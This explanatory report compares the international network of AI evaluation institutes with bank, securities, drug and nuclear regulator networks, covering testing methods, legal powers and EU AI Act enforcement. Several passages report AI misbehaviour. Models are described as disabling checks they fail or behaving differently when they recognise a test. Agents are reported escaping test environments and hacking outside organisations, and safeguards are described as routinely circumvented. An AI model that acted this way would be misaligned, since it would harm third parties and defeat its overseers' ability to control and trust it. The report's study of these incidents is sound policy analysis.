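# How cooperation on frontier AI evaluation differs from established networks of financial, drug and nuclear regulators

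## What is being compared, and why?

Since November 2023, several governments have set up public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Bodies from nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through a standing international network. Bank supervisors, securities commissions, medicines agencies and nuclear safety authorities have cooperated in similar ways for decades, exchanging information and writing common standards. People who design international arrangements for AI often propose copying these older networks.

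### Regulatory networks

A regulatory network is a standing group of national regulators that cooperate directly, usually without a treaty. The participants are officials such as bank supervisors and drug assessors, not diplomats. National law gives most members the power to demand information, inspect premises, approve or restrict products and fine firms. The network itself usually has none of these powers. It drafts standards, which take effect only where members implement them under their own law.

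The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does this work in banking. The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries created it at the end of 1974, and central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions now belong to it. It is best known for the Basel accords, which set the minimum capital a bank must hold against losses. Under its charter, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. A bank in Frankfurt or Toronto must still meet the Basel minimums because European and Canadian authorities wrote them into their own rules.

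The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does comparable work for the regulators of stock and bond markets, with members in about 130 jurisdictions. It publishes principles of securities regulation and administers a memorandum under which signatories help one another with investigations. The memorandum creates no binding obligation, but it works because the signatories' domestic law contains a legal gateway, a provision that lets a regulator pass confidential information to a foreign counterpart.

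For medicines, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) includes the regulated industry as well as regulators. Regulators and pharmaceutical trade associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, and agencies from Brazil, China, South Korea and elsewhere joined later. It writes guidelines on how to show that a drug is pure, safe and effective, and a common format for applications, so that a company can prepare one body of evidence for several agencies. The guidelines have no force until a regulator adopts them, and even then the US Food and Drug Administration issues them as non-binding guidance. Medicines agencies also practise reliance, in which one regulator uses another's inspection or assessment in place of its own, mostly under agreements separate from the ICH.

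Nuclear safety regulators cooperate through a less tidy set of arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation with a founding statute, publishes safety standards that most states are free to follow or not. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 is a binding treaty, but it mainly requires its parties to submit national reports for review by their peers. In Europe, members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association agree on reference levels for reactor safety and voluntarily undertake to apply them. IAEA safeguards are a separate activity, in which inspectors check, under legally binding agreements, whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often mean safeguards, but the cooperation between safety regulators is less intrusive and closer to what the AI bodies do.

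### AI institutes and their tests

An AI institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The two most active are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese bodies shared three traits at the start: they were technical government institutions, had a mandate tied to the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office was the exception, since it also enforces the EU's AI legislation. The paper put the British budget at about £100 million and the American one at $10 million for 2024/25.

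The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

An institute first needs access to the model it wants to evaluate. Once a model is on the market, the institute can use it as any customer would, and it needs no permission to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, requires the developer's help. In the United States, developers provide that help through agreements with CAISI. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security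 Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

A tester needs much more from the developer than a login. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, based on its first year of work, asks for the version of the model meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also asks for a way to turn safeguards off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Testers need the "helpful only" version and the ability to turn safeguards off because a refusal is evidence about the safeguards but reveals little about what the model could do for someone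 who got past them.

The evaluators then settle what they are trying to measure. The British institute starts from risk models, which trace how a given ability, in coding for instance, could lead to real damage such as an attack on critical infrastructure. It picks from several sorts of test:

- Automated question sets, which a second language model marks against a rubric written by experts.
- Agent tasks, in which the model works inside a scaffold, the software (tools, memory, prompts, control loop) that lets it act as an agent. In a "capture the flag" task, it has to find an item hidden in a target computer system.
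- Red teaming, in which specialists spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help out of it.
- Uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

The institute writes down its methods, baselines and scoring rules, and even drafts the report, before the model arrives, because the release date may be days away.

A good deal of the work after that is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings and scaffold until the model shows what it can do. Too little elicitation understates the model's ability. Evaluators tune on one set of tasks and score on another, because tuning on the scored tasks would overstate the model's ability. The British institute described three tiers of effort as an ideal it was still working towards. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and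 reporting. A standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming takes several weeks. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next.

The scores then need checking, for reasons that would be unusual in most laboratories. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) warns evaluators that a model may have looked up the answers online or disabled the check it was failing, and that a provider may have served a degraded version of the model. The model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises the test and may behave differently as a result. It may notice the test without mentioning it. The main remedy is to read the transcripts.

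After an evaluation, the institute reports its findings, to the developer before release if possible. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" to certify a model as safe. An AI institute's report informs a decision that somebody else makes, whereas a drug agency's assessment ends in a licence or a refusal.

### The Network

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the plan for a network of institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as shared research and jointly developed evaluations. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the members as Australia, Canada, the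 European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as chair. Kenya became a member, but Germany and Italy, which had signed the founding statement, did not. China, which has several leading AI developers, is not a member.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) agreed on a mission statement that described their institutes and offices as "technical organisations". They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They also presented a first joint testing exercise, in which several institutes test the same model with an agreed method and compare their results. Measurement laboratories have long run trials of this kind, called interlaboratory comparisons, in which each laboratory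 measures the same item to see how far their results differ.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES; "the Network" from here on). The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom took the new role of Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change in terms of long-term priorities and public trust. By contrast, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the purpose of CAISI's participation as furthering practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Bank supervisors also defend national interests in Basel, but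 they seldom say so in press releases.

The Network produces guidance. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed and five they had not resolved. Most of the agreed points are general, such as stating the objective first, reporting the uncertainty and making the work repeatable. The unresolved ones include how much evaluators should disclose and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The first full best-practice document followed in July, when members met again in Seoul. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover agent evaluations, red teaming, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, which make up much of what an institute does before a release. The next documents are to give particular attention to agents, according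 to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The Network cannot make binding rules. It has no treaty behind it, and the third-party evaluators to whom it addresses its guidance may ignore it. This is a weak contrast with the older networks, since the Basel Committee cannot bind anybody either. The difference is in what members can do with an agreement. Basel Committee members can impose an agreed capital ratio at home, while most Network members can only use an agreed testing method themselves or recommend it.

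### Uses of the comparison

Proposals for international AI bodies have drawn on existing institutions from the start. A few months before the first AI institutes existed, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions and compared each to existing ones. A scientific commission would resemble the UN's climate panel, a joint safety research project would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a partnership to widen access to AI would follow the vaccine alliance Gavi. For a body that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a footnote cites the International Civil Aviation Organization, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. These three are quite different from each other, and only the first two have founding treaties. Ho and colleagues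 doubted that such a body could update its standards fast enough to keep up with AI progress.

Nuclear governance has drawn the most attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on its lessons for AI. Throughout that literature, critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies, not states, lead development, that the technology changes faster than institutions do, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. They add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

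Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. An analogy can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help to describe a rivalry even where the technology differs. It can make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. It can also serve as a warning, by showing that a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not hold in AI. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less help to an official who wants to know whether a particular procedure will work in a new place. Hatz concedes that transferring a policy directly requires closer similarity than these other uses do.

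A difference between two fields counts against borrowing a practice only if it removes a condition on which the practice depends. Banks, drugs and reactors have little in common, yet their regulators share some practices. CSIS suggests that AI institutes could follow the model of the US road safety agency, which crashes new cars and awards them up to five stars. That practice depends on three conditions. The agency can buy its test cars from dealers without the manufacturer's consent, the next car off the line is nearly identical to the one it wrecked, and crash dummy readings have a known relation to human injuries. An AI institute that rated models already on sale could also buy access like any customer, so its lack of statutory power would do little harm, but it would have more trouble meeting the other two conditions. For unreleased models, the lack of statutory power matters a great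 deal unless the developer agrees to provide access, and then the practice lasts only as long as the developer is willing.

Four differences come up most often when people argue that the older networks are a poor model for the AI institutes:

- **Legal powers.** The older regulators can compel firms to open their books and premises, while most AI institutes see what developers agree to show them.
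- **Stability of the thing regulated.** A licensed drug or reactor design stays much the same for years, while a frontier model may change, or give way to a successor, within months.
- **Maturity of measurement.** The older regulators work with measures whose meaning and error they broadly agree on, while AI institutes are still working out what their tests measure.
- **National-security competition.** Governments treat frontier AI as a strategic asset and hesitate to share access even with allies: Washington had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, a request it has since reversed, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

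Each of these describes both the AI institutes and the older regulators, and both descriptions need checking. For example, the Basel Committee met for more than a decade before it agreed on a common measure of bank capital. If its members cooperated usefully in those years, at least some of their cooperation did not require an agreed measure.

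## What legal powers do the older regulators have that AI institutes lack?

The claim that older regulators can compel firms while AI institutes can only ask refers to five separate powers: to demand information, to inspect, to approve something before anyone uses it, to restrict or withdraw it later, and to impose penalties. Few regulators hold all five in full, and they use some far more than others.

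### Three regulators with statutory powers

The older regulators' legal powers vary. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a member of the Basel Committee, supervises national banks.

| Power | FDA (drugs) | NRC (reactors) | OCC (national banks) |
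|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Trial data before approval, safety reports afterwards: 21 U.S.C. 355(b), (k) | Written statements under oath during the life of a licence: 42 U.S.C. 2232 | Regular and special financial reports: 12 U.S.C. 161 |
| Inspect | Factories and their records: 21 U.S.C. 374 | Licensed sites and activities: 42 U.S.C. 2201(o) | All the affairs of the bank: 12 U.S.C. 481 |
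| Approve before use | Each new drug: 21 U.S.C. 355(a) | Each reactor: 42 U.S.C. 2131, 2133 | The bank, but not each product: 12 U.S.C. 26, 27 |
| Restrict or withdraw | Withdrawal of approval, limits on distribution: 21 U.S.C. 355(e), 355-1 | Orders to licensees, revocation: 42 U.S.C. 2201, 2236 | Cease-and-desist orders, receivership: 12 U.S.C. 1818(b), 191 |
| Penalise | Mostly criminal penalties through the courts, civil fines for some violations: 21 U.S.C. 333 | Civil fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation: 42 U.S.C. 2282 | Civil fines in three tiers, and removal of managers: 12 U.S.C. 1818(i), (e) |

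A company must file an application with the FDA before it tests a drug on people, and the agency then has 30 days to stop the trial. To sell the drug, the company must supply "substantial evidence" that it works. FDA inspectors may enter the factory at reasonable times, read production records and take samples. If the owner refuses them entry, the factory's drugs legally count as adulterated, which makes it illegal to sell them.

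The FDA has more trouble taking a drug off the market than keeping one out. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the maker ran a further trial. The results, which came in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, held a hearing in 2022 and ended the approval in April 2023. It cannot order a recall of most drugs. Instead it asks the manufacturer to recall the drug, and the manufacturer usually agrees, partly because the government could otherwise go to court to seize the stock.

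The case of Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, involved most of the NRC's powers. In August 2001 the NRC required operators of similar reactors to report on cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The NRC had the power to issue the order, but it accepted the owner's assurances instead and let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers soon found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspectors at the site had missed the damage. The reactor stayed shut for two years, until the NRC allowed a restart, and in 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million.

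A national bank needs approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to open, but it can usually launch a new kind of loan without asking. The OCC makes up for this by examining the bank. Its examiners may question the bank's officers under oath, and federal law requires a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In October 2024, the OCC fined TD Bank's American subsidiaries $450 million after they failed to stop money laundering, and capped their total assets until they repaired their controls.

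Bank supervisors do not license products either, so the lack of a licence for AI models is a smaller difference than it seems. But all three American agencies have the right to inspect the firms they regulate, and a firm that refuses faces legal consequences.

### What the Network's members can do

The EU is the only Network member that has given these powers to the body that carries out evaluations. Most other members created their institutes by executive decision, which was quick but could not impose duties on private companies.

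| Member | Body in the Network | Legal basis | Its own powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Government decision, 2025 | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government programme, 2024 | None |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Commission decision and AI Act, 2024 | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, fine |
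| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which joins up existing public bodies | Government decision, 2025 | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a public IT agency | Government decision, 2024 | None |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when the Network began | None | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at a university research centre | Government designation, 2024 | None |
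| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a public research institute | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | None; the science ministry holds powers |
| United Kingdom | AISI, in the science and technology department | Government decision, 2023 | None |
| United States | CAISI, in NIST | Commerce Department decision, 2023; renamed 2025 | None; developers grant access by agreement |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest to the European model. Article 12 provides for the AI Safety Institute and gives it research tasks, such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. The minister of science holds the enforcement powers. Under Article 40, the minister can demand documents from a company suspected of breaking certain duties, send officials into its premises to examine records, and order it to stop or correct the violation. These duties include risk management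 for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. European officials who supervise models have no such power of entry. Korea's fines are far lower than Europe's, at no more than 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, requires businesses to cooperate with government policy. The state may investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice, but the Act gives the Japanese institute no powers. It also sets no penalties. A company that refused to cooperate might be embarrassed, because Japanese firms often follow official guidance, but it would not breach an enforceable duty.

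### The European exception

The EU AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Office could talk to providers from the start, but could compel them to comply only from 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text), the European Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

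If the documents are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for source code and for access through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how deep this access can go. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state as they work. They can have all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. NRC rules similarly bar staff at a reactor from spreading the word that an inspector has arrived.

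A British evaluator needs the developer's agreement to get access to a model for testing. EU officials can require this access, but Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let them enter a developer's offices and go through its files, as FDA and OCC inspectors can. They depend on what the company hands over to learn about the model's training history and earlier safety problems.

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine. The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so worrying documents from the provider are not enough without an evaluation. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission may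 make them binding and close the matter.

No company needs permission to release a model in the EU. The closest equivalent to a power of prior approval is the implementing regulation's provision for urgent cases. Where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. The burden is still on the Commission to justify keeping the model off the market, whereas in drug regulation the company must make its case before it can sell the drug.

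Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if the provider infringes the Act, fails to supply correct information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to all four grounds. The provider has a right to reply before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

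Later amendments have not changed these powers. The "AI Omnibus" law of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. However, providers have until August 2027 to bring into compliance models that were on the market before August 2025.

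#### Use of the powers so far

The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a fallback when talks fall short. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Commission's first formal letters to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the supervisors "very cooperative" before that date and noticeably more demanding after it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the letters to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

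A second set of requests followed two incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations without permission. The AI Office wrote to both companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. Any AI institute could have read what the companies chose to disclose, but the AI Office had the statutory power to insist on more.

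In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December it was assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, adds that the decision could slip into January. Of the powers in the four articles, the Commission had by then publicly used only the power to demand information.

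The two cases may also test how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape while their developer is still testing them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that the exclusion covers an escape from a laboratory. The Commission could answer that duties to manage systemic risk make little sense if they begin only at release. If the companies' argument succeeded, the AI Office would be weakest in the period before release, when AISI and CAISI do some of their most useful work. The FDA had the same gap until 1962, when Congress gave it control over human trials.

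Staff numbers also limit the Office. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. In 2024, the NRC had nearly 3,000 staff to oversee 94 operating power reactors, as well as nuclear fuel and radioactive materials. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch, but three civil-society groups point out in a letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results.

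### American measures in 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, US federal policy has relied on agreements, though in 2026 it began to use regulatory terms.

An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to test how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials finished it by the August deadline, but participation is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the government had still not published it. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the tests measured or whether a company had passed them.

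On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, steps to stop models from hacking other systems, assessments by independent auditors, and board committees to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also suggested a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

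Ten days later the administration went further, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form during testing. The White House's AI task force announced that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies might well comply to protect their government contracts and goodwill. But the FDA can take a manufacturer to court for failing to report, while the task force did not explain what it could do if a company did not comply.

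California has a firmer rule on incident reporting than the federal government. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days to finish its work and has commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it set deadlines for the September promises. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards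 and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

These audits could be useful, especially if the auditors see how a company works day to day. But each developer hires its own auditor, and CAISI has no role in any of the five deadlines. Banks also pay for their own external audits, but the OCC still examines the banks itself. Without a public examiner also checking the developers, the government will find it hard to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

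### Voluntary access or a statute?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to how quickly it started. The UK set up its institute in November 2023 and was testing models within months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before the AI Office could compel a developer to do anything. Legislators also had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, because the original proposal contained none.

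They also argue that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives this some support. The company gave British testers unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which together could have let an attacker take over the session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A formal information request, with its stated legal basis, purpose and deadline, would be unlikely to work that quickly.

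AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The tests find real faults, but the number shows little about how serious these were or how many the developers would have found anyway. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but doing so had become harder. For biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Developers appear to be learning from such tests. They also released all these models with safeguards that AISI knew how to break, and AISI had no power to object.

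One argument for a statute is that companies can refuse voluntary testing, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers promised to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given AISI anything like access before release. Participation has improved a great deal since then, but it is still voluntary.

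Even willing companies may be unable to keep their promises. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recall that AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after a request from the White House. A British statute would not have been a clean solution, because it would have left American companies with a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from their own government.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, has made the fullest case for learning from drug regulation. *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed approval gates for the most capable models, with the burden of proof on developers and a regulator entitled to the information it needs. The institute has also argued that AISI's tests can do little for public safety unless somebody can act on a bad result, if necessary by blocking a release. This is the strongest objection to the voluntary system, because neither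 more access nor better tests would give anyone that power. The proposal for approval gates is harder to accept, because a regulator would need a standard for refusing a model. Drug agencies can refuse a drug that fails to beat a placebo, but AISI itself considers the science too young to certify any model as safe.

Statutes also have drawbacks, since developers may respond by withholding their products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Large developers are unlikely to give up the whole European market, but they might give up a smaller one. The UK would have to consider this before making access a condition of sale.

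The argument that legal powers destroy trust is less convincing. The AI Office prefers talks to formal requests, and the FDA gets most of its recalls by asking, though companies know they could face enforcement if they refuse. A government can also separate testing from enforcement. In South Korea, the institute tests and the ministry enforces, so a researcher who finds a weakness does not also decide on the fine. If developers are as open with the Korean institute as with AISI, the argument about trust will be much weaker.

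Neither Britain nor the United States is close to giving its AI institute statutory powers. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models, but AISI still had no power to compel access in November 2026. In March 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords that proposed an AI Authority, which would mainly have coordinated existing regulators rather than tested frontier models. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

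US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over concerns about AI, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and could veto a new bill.

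A narrower law would be easier to defend than either Senate bill. It could give an institute the right to obtain a model and the documents it needs for testing, with a fine for refusal, and postpone the question of approval until the tests can support a decision. The institute's powers would then be closer to the OCC's than the FDA's, since a bank supervisor can get the information it needs without approving each product.

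## How do legal powers make cooperation between regulators work?

A regulator's legal powers also help its foreign counterparts. They let it collect records a counterpart needs, carry out inspections a counterpart can accept in place of its own, and turn an agreed standard into a rule that firms must follow. AI institutes also share information, divide up work and write common guidance, but for most of them the results depend on what developers agree to and what other parts of government choose to do.

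### Sharing information

Suppose the French securities regulator suspects that someone used inside knowledge of a takeover to buy shares in a Paris company through a broker in Singapore. It has no power over the broker, but under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) it can write to the Singaporean regulator, describing the facts, the records it wants and the French laws that the buyer may have broken. The Singaporean regulator searches its own files and, if they are not enough, orders the broker to produce records of who held the account, what they bought, when and at what price. It can also question the people involved. It cannot refuse on the ground that the trade would have been legal in Singapore. The French regulator can use the records to pursue the buyer but must otherwise keep them confidential.

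Singaporean law lets the regulator demand the broker's records for a foreign investigation, even if it has no interest of its own in the case, and send them abroad without the broker's consent. IOSCO's memorandum cannot grant these powers, so IOSCO checks that a regulator has both before letting it sign.

An applicant answers nine questions about its powers and attaches the laws that support each answer. Officials from other member regulators compare the answers with the laws, a screening group makes a recommendation, and a committee of three IOSCO chairs decides. A regulator that fails learns which provisions it cannot meet. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests using this result to seek new legislation, and the regulator can reapply once it has the missing powers.

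IOSCO also put pressure on members that had not signed the memorandum. In 2013 it began to bar them from nominating candidates for its leadership, according to Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation*. It did so because jurisdictions outside the memorandum could become safe havens for wrongdoers, as the law firm CMS explained in *IOSCO* (2013). A regulator now has to sign to become a full member.

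The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 two decades later, according to IOSCO (2022). Requests for information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. These figures do not show how many requests led to a fine or a conviction, and a regulator can still refuse a request on grounds of public interest or "essential national interest". But regulators would be unlikely to send thousands of requests a year if they rarely got useful answers.

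In 2017 IOSCO added a more demanding version of the memorandum, which requires signatories to have further powers, such as the power to obtain telephone records. The Malaysian, Kenyan and Spanish regulators signed it in 2025, joining 27 others, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The original memorandum has 131 signatories, by IOSCO's latest count, so even in this well-established network, many members probably still lack some of the powers that closer cooperation requires.

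#### The position of AI institutes

An AI institute can publish its own methods and software without asking anyone. But it generally needs a developer's consent before giving another institute what it learned from that developer, such as details of safeguards or the results of tests on an unreleased model, because it holds this information under voluntary agreements. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

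A developer's consent is sometimes enough for evaluators in different countries to work together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the companies' cooperation. But a developer can agree to share with Britain and refuse to share with South Korea or Kenya, and it has the least reason to agree when the findings are embarrassing. Securities regulators can exchange records without the permission of suspected insider dealers, and would catch few of them if they needed it.

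The FDA had a similar problem before 2012, when it needed a company's written consent to give foreign regulators certain trade secrets from its inspections and investigations, as FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains. Congress then created a legal gateway, now in section 379 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The head of the FDA must certify that the foreign government has the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and that government must promise in writing to protect them. For example, the FDA has certified Britain's Veterinary Medicines Directorate, which can therefore receive American trade secrets that the British AI institute could get only with a company's permission.

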